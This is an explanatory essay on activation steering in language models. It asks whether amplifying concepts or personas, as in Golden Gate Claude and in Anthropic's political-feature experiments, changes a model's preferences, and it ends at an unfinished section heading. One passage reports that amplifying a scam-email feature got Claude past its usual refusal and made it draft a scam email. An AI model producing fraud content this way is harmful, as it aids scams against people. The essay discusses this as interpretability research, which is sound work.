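# What steering a language model's concepts and personas shows about its preferences

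## What is steering, and what is the dispute about its results?

Steering changes a language model's output by altering the numbers it computes while producing each word. Researchers usually do this by adding a fixed list of numbers at some point in the computation, leaving the user's request and the model's trained weights unchanged. Some of the results look as if steering had changed the model's preferences, and it is hard to say when that description is right.

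Two experiments illustrate the difficulty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, amplified an internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an AI assistant, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported that the model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any query. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and had it choose one of each pair to complete. They added a direction to the model's internal representation of the words of one task and subtracted it from that of the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when they subtracted the direction and about 99% of the time when they added it.

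These results don't directly show that Claude came to love the bridge or that Gemma came to want the task. Steering may only have made Claude more likely to use words about the bridge. Gemma did at least make a choice, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by wanting something, but steering might have worked through some property of the task other than its appeal. Templeton and colleagues write that steering can modify a model's "demeanor, preferences, stated goals, and biases", and these may need quite different explanations.

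### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Braun (2025) describes the process in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A program splits the text into tokens and looks up each one's ID number, so that "cat" might become 1777. The model replaces this number with a vector, a list of often more than a thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens (the vector for "bank" can change to reflect a river mentioned earlier), and another step transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, perhaps "sleeps", adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to get the next.

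An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer. Each layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the activation is a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The paper describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where what one layer adds stays unless a later layer deletes it.

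Steering uses this arrangement. If an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 20, layer 21 processes it exactly as if layer 20 had added it.

Steering is useful because many recognisable concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. Moving the activations along one of these directions makes the concept stronger or weaker. Braun thinks there is a lot of support for the claim that some concepts work this way, but that it is almost certainly false that all of them do in current models.

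### The steering formula

The standard intervention is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer for one token, v is the steering vector, α is the steering strength, and h′ is the activation that the later layers receive instead of h.

Suppose a model had activations of only two numbers, with h = (2, −1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then αv = (3, 4) and h′ = (5, 3). We can measure how much of the direction v an activation contains by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. This gives 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4 before steering and 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4 afterwards. The amount rises by 5, the value of α, because v has length 1. A negative α would lower it. Steering a real model uses the same addition on longer lists of numbers (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019), and the experimenter decides whether to apply it at every token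 or only at some.

The effect of steering depends on its strength, α. A weak push has no visible effect, and a very strong one makes the output incoherent. At around 100 times a feature's normal maximum, Templeton and colleagues typically got nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Between these extremes, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering methods, that responses followed the user's instruction less well as strength increased, whichever method they used. A strange answer under strong steering may therefore be a sign of damage, so evidence about preferences has to come from strengths at which the model still responds coherently and follows instructions.

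### Where steering vectors come from

The formula leaves open how to find v. There are three common sources, and they differ in what they entitle anyone to conclude.

**Differences between averages.** The experimenter collects texts that show some property and texts that lack it, records the activations for both, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h | property present) − mean(h | property absent)

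The simplest version of steering uses a single pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result to a model's activations while it completed the sentence "I hate you because". Steering changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. A persona vector is the difference between the activations for responses that show a character trait and those for responses that don't.

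The method takes little compute, but v captures everything that separates the two sets of texts. If the friendly responses also happen to be longer, the "friendliness" vector will partly represent length. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, point out that a direction estimated from limited data can include other factors that occur alongside the intended one. They also leave open whether models use the separation between the two sets that such a vector captures.

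**Features from a sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations out of a large stock of directions, using only a few at a time. Templeton and colleagues write the reconstruction as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction and each fᵢ is a number, zero or above, for how active that direction is on the current token. Training penalises two things at once, the error in the reconstruction and the total activity of the directions. The second penalty keeps most of the fᵢ at zero. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, and on an average token fewer than 300 were active.

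A feature is a direction of this kind that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present. Researchers label a feature after looking at the texts on which it is most active, rather than specifying the concept in advance. This is how they came across the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. To steer with a feature, they use its direction dᵢ as v.

**Weights of a linear probe.** A linear probe is a weighted sum of activation values, w·h + b, whose weights are fitted to predict a quantity, such as whether a sentence is true or, for Gilg and colleagues, how highly the model ranks a task in its choices. The list of weights w is a direction, so it can serve as v. But the weights are fitted only to predict the quantity. A probe can succeed by using something that merely correlates with the quantity, in which case steering along w might have no effect.

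Wu and colleagues measured how often this gap occurs in practice. Using 500 concepts and two small Gemma models, they tested how well each kind of direction detects a concept in text and how well it makes the model write about the concept while staying fluent and on task.

| Direction | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (maximum 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
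| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as any other method, but they were worse at steering than plain autoencoder features. (Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, far above all three.) A method can therefore be good at detecting a concept without being good at controlling it. That makes it more interesting that a probe direction moved Gemma's choices as far as it did, although choosing between two tasks is a different test from writing about a concept.

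### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

The bridge experiment did not use the formula above in its plain form. Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature, meaning that they held its activity at a fixed value c whatever the text was. In the notation used so far, with f for the feature's activity before the intervention,

h′ = h + (c − f)v

If c = 5 and the feature is inactive, clamping adds 5v. If the feature is already at 4, clamping adds 1v, and if it is at 7, clamping subtracts 2v. Plain addition with α = 5 would add 5v in each case, so the feature would still vary with the text, but around a higher level. For the bridge, c was ten times the feature's highest value on the autoencoder's training data, and the clamp applied at every token.

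This difference in technique matters for preference because a feature held at one value across the whole prompt is equally strong on both options, so it cannot mark one as better. It can still influence the choice indirectly, for instance if the feature represents bridges and one option involves them. Gilg and colleagues instead steered the two options in opposite directions, which is closer to intervening on a comparison.

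### Origins

The idea is older than chat assistants. In 2013 researchers working on word vectors found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen", and by 2016 others had made faces smile in generated images by moving along a direction in the image model's latent space. A 2020 system, the Plug and Play Language Model, used a separate classifier to adjust a language model's activations while it wrote. The term "steering vector" appears in Subramani and colleagues' *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), which used repeated adjustments to find a vector that would make a frozen model produce one particular sentence. A year later, Turner and colleagues computed their vectors by subtraction instead, which made the technique easy enough for almost anyone with access to a model's activations to try.

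### Personas and preferences

A language model can write in the voice of a pirate, a physicist or a customer-service agent, so a question about what it prefers should make clear which speaker is meant. A persona is the character that a model presents in a conversation. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it by the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona under this definition, if their values stay the same. A chat model's default persona is the Assistant, which *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes as the product of post-training. In this stage, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on selected conversations and on feedback about its answers.

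"Preference" also has two meanings here. A model's stated preferences are what it says it likes or values when someone asks, while its revealed preferences are what it picks when it must choose between options, as Gemma had to. The two can differ. For example, a model might say that it enjoys poetry most but choose the coding task nine times out of ten.

In experiments on attitudes to risk, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the directions that shift what models report about themselves are largely separate from those that shift what they do. So, at least for risk, a change in how a model describes itself is weak evidence that its choices have changed.

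### Three readings of a steering result

On the **association reading**, steering makes a topic and the words linked to it more likely without making the model favour anything, much as a person may hum an advertising jingle without liking the product. Turner and colleagues' experiments with a "weddings" vector fit this reading well, because the results can be explained without assuming that the model likes weddings. Adding the vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%, and the tokens whose probability rose most were mainly about weddings.

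On the **style reading**, steering changes a model's tone and self-description but not what its choices promote. Similarly, a hotel receptionist whose manager asks for more enthusiasm might tell every guest that she loves the city, yet still spend her weekends elsewhere. If this reading is right, a model steered to sound warm, cruel or eager will make roughly the same decisions as before when wording doesn't matter.

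According to the **preference reading**, steering changes a variable that ranks outcomes and guides choices across many situations. For example, someone who comes to value quiet might ask for a table at the back of a restaurant, rent a flat away from the main road and pay extra for the silent carriage. That one change in values explains all three choices, even though they have no vocabulary or manner in common. Gilg and colleagues distinguish between a model representing ice cream as cold and representing it as good. Only the second is an evaluation. Steering "cold" might change which dessert a model picks on a hot day, but it would do so by changing what the dessert seems to be like.

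Several of these readings can be true of a single vector. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector raises the probability of affectionate words and gives the text a warmer tone. It might also lead a model to pick the kinder of two actions when neither description contains an affectionate word, but a sentence completion can't show whether it does. The bridge result also fits more than one reading, since constant mentions of the landmark look like association, while "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is a change in self-description. Evidence of a preference would have to come from other behavior, such as Claude accepting a slower route or a worse answer for the sake of the bridge.

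## What must a preference do that an association does not?

A language model's choices are hard to separate from its talk because both are usually text. Philosophers have several accounts of what it takes to want something, and psychologists have an experiment that shows whether an animal is acting for the sake of an outcome. Together, these suggest five marks of a preference that we can use to judge the steering experiments.

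### Evaluation and description

Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation as one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. A descriptive representation encodes a property of the thing itself. For example, an ice cream is equally cold for everyone, but it can be good for a child on a hot afternoon and bad for the same child after three others. If the model's situation changes and the ice cream doesn't, the model's evaluation of it may change, but its representation of the coldness should not.

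Preferences and associations are easy to confuse in practice because the things a model favours usually have descriptive properties in common. If a model nearly always picks short, harmless tasks, a direction that tracks "short and harmless" would predict its choices very well without evaluating anything. Butlin, one of Gilg's coauthors, notes in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk on what it takes for a state to feel good or bad, that tracking something's goodness involves tracking some descriptive property anyway. What a state responds to is therefore not enough to make it an evaluation. Butlin adds that the state must also motivate an action that amounts to a stance for or against the thing, such as repeating or stopping an activity, pursuing or avoiding a situation, or approaching or withdrawing from an object.

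Butlin contrasts this with a person conditioned to turn left whenever they reach a certain junction. The junction causes the turn, but turning left is not a way of being for or against the junction. A steering vector that makes a model write "bridge" could be like this.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) give two conditions for representations of any kind. The internal state must reliably carry information about something, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state alters behaviour in a way that fits its content. In their example, researchers test whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural by training a probe to read this from the activations. They then remove that information and check whether the model's verbs stop agreeing with their subjects. For an evaluative representation,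 the behaviour that fits is choosing, pursuing or avoiding. If a vector changes only which nouns appear, the model is using it for something, but probably not for evaluation.

Unlike a mere cause, a representation must also be able to be wrong. When a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, Millière and Buckner suggest checking whether its internal state represented the subject as plural, and whether correcting that state corrects the verb. A similar check should be possible for preferences. If a model picks a task it normally avoids, that task should have had an unusually high value on that occasion along any direction that represents the model's evaluations.

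### What theories of desire ask of a language model

On the dispositional account of desire, which even its opponent, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder, calls the standard theory, to want something is to be inclined to do whatever would produce it if one's beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants coffee will walk to a closed café if they think it is open, but will put the kettle on if they know it is closed. The action depends on both the desire and the beliefs, so no single action always accompanies wanting coffee.

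Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply this account to language agents, which are language models inside a program that stores observations, memories and plans. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used the answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs and desires on every viable version of the dispositional account that doesn't require conscious experience.

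This seems right as a description of the agent, but it leaves open what the language model contributes. The goal was a sentence in a text file, which the program fed to the model when it was time to plan. So the party shows that a language model can serve a goal that someone has written down for it. A steering experiment has no such sentence, and the question is whether adding a vector can supply a goal instead.

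Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that a system wants whatever it makes most sense to say it wants, given everything it does and regardless of its internal structure. To avoid crediting thermometers with desires, Dennett adds that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. The association reading would explain steering results without beliefs or desires. If a rise in the probability of certain words accounts for a steering result, an interpretationist has no reason to attribute a preference as well.

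Representationalists require an internal state that represents the outcome and has the right role in producing behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do have internal representations of the world, but they are unsure whether these guide action steadily enough to count as beliefs or desires. They expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people but can inspect everything inside the models. Steering bears most directly on the representationalist account, because any change it causes in behaviour is evidence about the internal state's role.

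Another family of theories ties desire to learning from reward. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) starts from Arpaly and Schroeder's proposal that an organism desires something if its reward system treats that thing as a reward when it arrives. In Pober's version, the organism desires something if the system expects that thing to be rewarding. A deployed language model fits either version badly. Developers often use rewards to adjust a model's weights in training, but the weights stay fixed while it answers a user. Even in training, as Butlin points out, the reward typically comes after the network has processed an input, so it doesn't affect that processing. One exception is algorithm distillation, in which the network receives a record of past actions and rewards as part of its input and can adjust its next actions accordingly. So reward theories don't rule out desires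 in language models, but steering a model's choices is weak evidence that it has desires in this sense.

Butlin also requires more for desire than for agency. As Millière and Buckner report the argument, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs for their instrumental value (their usefulness for reaching a goal over several steps). Many language agents arguably qualify. To have desires, a system must also use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language agents fall short because their designers specify their goals. Butlin's handbook chapter *Desire in AI* (abstract on PhilPeople) considers arguments on both sides and suggests that cases from AI can help evaluate theories of desire.

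Some philosophers think that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about. If they are right and language models aren't conscious, then language models have no desires, and no experiment on their choices could show otherwise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it. They add that people could plausibly recognise what an alien species wanted without knowing whether its members felt anything. The five marks below don't require feeling, so a model that had all of them might or might not be conscious.

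### Can a system that mostly produces text have goals?

A language model mostly emits text, and Goldstein and Levinstein take seriously the worry that this range of actions is too narrow to reveal goals. They reply that some language models control machines. Google's PaLM-E, which joins a language model to a robotic arm, could find a bag of crisps among other objects and pick it up. They also argue that text alone gives enough room for action. A person who spent their whole life typing could obviously still want things, and much human work is already done by typing.

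In Goldstein and Levinstein's examples, models act by producing text. In bargaining games that Mei and colleagues studied, GPT-4 tended to accept a smaller share when responding to offers if it had previously made them. Coding agents break an objective into parts, write and test code, and revise the plan when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the objective came from the user's prompt, even though it is natural to describe such an agent as wanting the program to work. They also cite Millière's argument that present training methods produce shallow, prompt-sensitive tendencies without a clear hierarchy of goals behind them.

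Steering makes it even harder to infer a preference from text. A person saying "train" and a person boarding one are separate events, and we can observe either without the other. When a model answers "Train or coach?" with "train", there is only one event. A vector that raises the probability of train-related words would produce that answer, and so would a vector that makes the model favour trains. Although a bid at an auction is only a word, it is better evidence that someone wants a painting than an essay praising it, because the bid commits the bidder to paying. In the same way, a model's output is better evidence of a preference when it determines what the model will have to do next or what it will lose.

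Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious difficulty. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the behaviour as serving any one goal. They sketch two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its varying answers are evidence that it says things it doesn't believe.

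Neither reply helps much with interpreting steering. If preferences last only for a conversation, they may still explain what happens within it, but an experimenter has to show that a steered preference holds through several decisions in that conversation. And if everything a model says serves the goal of pleasing the user, its declarations of love for bridges or trains are evidence about what it takes users to want. (Whether a preference belongs to the model or only to its current persona is a separate problem.)

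### Pressing a lever for spoiled food

Animal psychologists had a similar problem. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may be pressing in order to get the food. Or the food may only have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat presses out of habit and the food plays no part in what it does now. In ordinary training the two explanations predict the same behaviour.

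Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated them in three steps. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food. The rats also received a second type, which arrived whatever they did. (In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in the other they alternated within each session.)

Next, away from the lever, the experimenters gave some of the rats an aversion to the food that pressing had earned, and gave the control group an aversion to the other food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the method. The rats ate sucrose pellets and then received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several such pairings, they ate fewer pellets.

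In the last step, the rats could press the lever again, but it produced nothing. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed it less than the control group did.

This test has to be run without food. If each press delivered a nauseating pellet, even a rat pressing from habit would soon press less, because the pellet would punish the movement directly. This probably happened to the rats in *Stimulus control of habits*. After they had come to dislike their pellets, they pressed as much as the controls while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed less before they could learn that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A link between lever and movement contains no information about the food, so the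 illness could not change it.

Both groups had been ill, so the difference between them can't be explained by illness making rats less active or less interested in food generally. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. But the result is a difference in the rate of pressing, so it doesn't show that habit had no influence.

Later work makes the experiment harder to interpret, in ways that matter for language models. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) warn that when behaviour fails to change, the experimenter may have altered the wrong thing. Making a rat thirsty instead of hungry ought to change how much it wants a sugar solution, but its lever pressing changes only if it has previously tasted the solution while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the pressing was a habit. One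 remedy is to check whether the loss of value affects another behaviour. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, rats with an aversion to their food kept pressing the lever at the usual rate but went to the food tray less often. The food had clearly lost its appeal, so the lever pressing was habitual. The same animal can therefore have a habit and a goal at once, and whether a behaviour is habitual or goal-directed has to be judged separately for each behaviour.

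The distance between action and outcome also matters. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Rats that became ill straight after the session cut back on the second action the next day, but not on the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar water again after the illness led rats to reduce the first action but did not affect the second. Balleine and colleagues explain that a learned signal for food influences actions close to the food, while earlier actions depend on how valuable the animal has found the food when consuming it. If so, simple association can produce what looks like a response to lost value in the action just before the outcome, so an earlier action is a better place to look for a goal.

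Behaviour that comes from association can also look so much like desire that only an unusual situation reveals the difference. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that has learned that a small visual signal means food is coming, and pecks at the signal. It looks as if the bird pecks because it wants the food. The experimenter then arranges that any peck cancels the food. The bird goes on pecking until the signal no longer predicts food, and then stops. The food then returns, the signal becomes attractive again, and the bird resumes pecking, which cancels the food again. One pigeon went through two full cycles of this in 40 trials. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that behaviour has to be tested where the usual connections between actions and results don't hold. An experiment on a language model has to separate praise from choice, because human writing is full of people who choose the things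 they praise, and a model steered towards praising trains may well write that it chooses them too.

### Five marks of a preference

Suppose researchers have a vector that makes a model talk about railways, and they want to know whether it also makes the model favour railways.

A preference ranks unlike options. We can use "cold" to compare an ice cream with a beer, but not with a holiday or a day off work, whereas "good" applies to all four. If steering has made the model prefer railways, the model should be able to rank a rail journey above a better hotel and below a cure for its user's illness, and its rankings should be consistent. On the association reading, the vector makes an option more attractive to the extent that its description is linked to railways, whatever the outcome would be. A proposal to close every railway in the country should therefore become more attractive too, although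 anyone who favoured railways would reject it. On the style reading, the rankings stay the same and only the model's comments on them change. Breadth matters because narrow systems can rank things too. Butlin mentions the value network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network evaluates possible future positions and so affects the program's moves, but it cannot compare a position with anything outside the game.

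A preference also involves trade-offs. If the model can earn 10 points by doing a railway task and more by doing something else, it should switch to the alternative at some number of points, and stronger steering should raise that number. On the association reading, there is no reason to expect a stable switching point, because the railway words are the same whether the alternative earns 11 points or 50, so their effect on the choice should be roughly the same too. On the style reading, the model might say it would give up anything for a train and then take the higher-scoring task exactly as before. If the model picks the railway task however many points the alternative earns, the result is hard to interpret, since strong steering may simply have stopped it from comparing numbers. It would help to check that the model still prefers 50 points to 11 when railways aren't involved.

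If one way of reaching an outcome closes, a model that prefers that outcome looks for another way to reach it. This follows from the dispositional account, on which a change in beliefs should change the action even though the desire stays the same. Suppose the model can open an archive of railway photographs only by first completing an insurance form. A model that wanted the photographs would fill in the form, or find a password if it learned that one would work instead. Association should draw the model towards steps that mention railways, and the form doesn't mention them. On the style reading, the model takes the same steps as an unsteered model but describes them with more enthusiasm. This mark counts only if the prompt doesn't state the goal, because otherwise the model may be following a written instruction, like the agent with the Valentine's Day party.

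Another mark of a preference, from Adams and Dickinson's experiment, is that behaviour changes when the value of an outcome changes. A model might learn early in a conversation that one tool returns railway photographs and another returns recipes, and learn later that the photographs are now forgeries that would mislead the user. If the model had been using the first tool to get the photographs, it should use it less, even before it has seen a forgery. On the association reading, the news should affect the choice only if its words are linked to the words of the choice, so if the tools have neutral names such as "K" and "M", the model should keep using the first tool as often as before. On the style reading, it might express regret but make the same choice.

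A deployed model could pass this test even though its weights never change, because the test requires only that the model adjust to new information within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do this, in reply to a parallel objection about beliefs. But a failure would be ambiguous while the steering vector is switched on. If the vector itself represents the photographs as good, adding it at every token could cancel out the bad news, much as a rat might go on pressing if someone kept restoring its appetite.

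Finally, a preference holds across response formats. A model that favours railway tasks should favour them when it picks option A or B, when it divides ten hours between projects, and when it starts work on one of two files. On the association reading, the effect should be large in free writing, which has room for words about railways, and small when the answer is a letter or a number. On the style reading, too, the effect should shrink as the format leaves less room for tone.

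An apparent success can depend on the format of the test. Millière and Buckner describe work by Levinstein and Herrmann on probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they had been trained on, so they had presumably learned something that only tends to accompany truth. A direction that seems to control preference might fail in the same way when the question changes from "Which would you rather do?" to "Which would you rather avoid?" But failure in a single format is limited evidence against a preference, because, as Millière and Buckner also stress, a system can have an ability and still perform badly due to an unrelated demand of the task. For example, if a model can't divide ten hours sensibly between projects without steering, its failure to do so under steering is no reason to think it has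 no preference.

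## When one concept is amplified, does the model come to like it?

Golden Gate Claude is the best-known result of steering, and we can explain almost everything it said without supposing that it liked the bridge. Some of its answers look like choices, though, and in Anthropic's later experiments with political features, steering changed which options the model picked. Studies of models' favourite animals, which began in 2025, are more direct tests of what a model likes, but they measure how often an animal's name appears in the answers, which is much narrower than a preference.

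### How Anthropic found and used the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The bridge feature came from the largest one. To check what it responded to, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate roughly 1,000 passages on which the feature was active. Where the feature was most active, the passage nearly always referred to the bridge. The feature detects more than the English words "Golden Gate", since it also responded to discussions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian. It even responded to a picture of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

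At weaker levels, the feature also responds to similar bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, the median passage on which the feature is active is irrelevant to the bridge. The critique compares naming a feature after its strongest examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". In the demonstration, the clamp held the feature far above the level that any text in the autoencoder's training data had produced, so the steered answers are a poor guide to what the feature does on ordinary text.

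Later the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to the steered model for 24 hours. Anthropic had changed only the model's activations, without telling it to pretend to be a bridge or training it on new examples.

### Does the bridge talk amount to liking the bridge?

When asked how to spend $10, Golden Gate Claude would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Ordinary Claude says it has no physical form because it is an AI model, but Anthropic reported that the steered version described its physical form as "the iconic bridge itself".

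Steering could have produced the toll answer just by making the bridge a very likely topic. The answer had to be about spending $10, and a toll is the obvious way to connect that to the bridge. This answer looks more like a preference than the others do, since a person who spends their money on crossing a bridge presumably likes it, but Claude was recommending how to spend the user's money and gave up nothing itself. The love story can be explained in the same way. The request calls for a lover and a beloved, so the story casts the car as the lover and the bridge as the beloved, and any affection in it belongs to the car.

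Claude's claim that its physical form is a bridge is the hardest to explain as a preference, because liking something doesn't usually make people believe they are that thing. A change in Claude's preferences wouldn't explain why it describes itself differently. A large rise in the probability of bridge words would, because it would affect any sentence that needs a noun, including one that begins "I am".

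Claude may also have misread the question. The clamp held the bridge feature far above its normal range while Claude processed the user's words too, including "your" in "What is your physical form?", so Claude may have answered as though the user were talking to the bridge. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024), lists steering the user's words as a limitation of the method, because it may have unintended effects on how the model processes its input.

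The style reading can account for the odd self-description, but not for the toll, which is a change in advice rather than in tone.

The features closest to the bridge feature also suggest that it represents a topic. Anthropic measured the distances between features and found Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* nearby. All of these relate to San Francisco, and the earthquake isn't appealing. This isn't conclusive, since later layers could still compute an evaluation from a topic feature.

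Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to showing a change in what Claude was willing to do. Claude normally refuses to write a scam email. Anthropic found a feature that was active when Claude read such emails, amplified it strongly and repeated the request, and Claude drafted one. Again, association might be enough to explain this. Claude could continue the conversation with either a refusal or a scam email, and making scam text much more likely can displace the refusal. A model that had come to favour fraud would presumably also do things like protect a scam from discovery, which the example doesn't show. Anthropic's bridge examples also don't include a question that would distinguish favouring the bridge from talking about it, such as whether to demolish it.

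### Steering can change which option a model picks

The October follow-up reported counts rather than anecdotes. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics, at nine strengths between −20 and 20, and had it answer multiple-choice questions. This format is useful here because the model only picks an option, which leaves little room for words associated with the feature to appear in the answer.

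Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little damage to the model's scores on tests of general and medical knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of the decline. The model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered six completions, some with "he" and some with "she". With a feature for awareness of gender bias at strength 5, it wrote one completion with "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it opened with "Hi there" and discussed women in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence.

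Within the safe range, steering had large effects on the model's answers to questions about abortion and immigration. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | +50 | +22 |
| Left-wing ideologies | −47 | about −25 |
| Political neutrality | +18 | +24 |

The simplest form of the association reading can explain why an anti-abortion feature produces anti-abortion answers, but it has more trouble explaining the feature's effect on answers about immigration. The feature doesn't appear to be active on texts about immigration, yet it changed those answers much more than a feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers, which changed them by only 4 points. So the anti-abortion feature must have done more than promote its own topic.

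Anthropic suggests that the features' concepts may be correlated. In American politics, people who oppose abortion are also more likely to want less immigration, and a model trained on their writing could learn to expect both views from the same speaker. Prompts have a similar effect. Durmus told the unsteered model to hold various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It gave anti-immigration answers 16% of the time if it was supposed to support abortion rights generally, and 51% of the time if it was supposed to oppose abortion generally. A model can answer as such a speaker would without ranking outcomes by that speaker's values, as an actor can. (Steering towards a character trait raises the same problem more directly.)

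Prompts telling the model to oppose abortion "strongly" also produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than prompts telling it to oppose abortion "generally" (83%). If the prompts had given the model a preference, the stronger prompt should have had at least as large an effect.

The result for political neutrality is ambiguous too. Steering with that feature raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic takes to indicate neutrality. But a model that chose between two stances at random would also score 50%.

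We may not be able to tell from a feature's label whether steering with it will push a model for or against something. Raising the feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%, although "awareness" sounds like opposition to bias. Anthropic explains that the labels describe the topics of the texts that activate a feature and don't necessarily indicate a direction. Some features did have the effect their labels suggest, such as one for multiple perspectives and balance, which reduced age bias by 17%. But a feature that marks a topic need not be for or against it, as a preference must be.

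### The Eiffel Tower on an open model

Researchers outside Anthropic later tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with public weights, as obsessed with the Eiffel Tower as Claude had been with the Golden Gate Bridge. They found a feature in the 15th of the model's 32 layers that was most active on texts about the tower, and added the feature's direction to the model's activations at various strengths.

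It was harder than they had expected. The best strength was about twice the feature's highest recorded activity, and much stronger steering produced repetitive nonsense. They couldn't explain why Claude had stayed coherent at ten times its feature's maximum. A judge model then rated 400 answers from 0 to 2. At the best strength, the answers averaged 1.03 for including the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Telling the model to mention the tower in every answer scored higher on all three measures. Clamping the feature brought the tower up more often than adding its direction did, without making the answers worse. Steering with eight tower features at once was hardly better than steering with one.

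At strength 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business showed no obvious influence of the tower. At strength 11, the business ideas included the tower, and the answer to "Who are you?" was gibberish. If steering made the model fond of the tower, it would be strange for this to affect its claimed identity before its advice. The association reading explains this order better, because a short question about identity gives the model little else to talk about, while a question about business suggests plenty of other words. But these are single examples and may not hold for other prompts.

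### How a list of numbers can give a model a favourite animal

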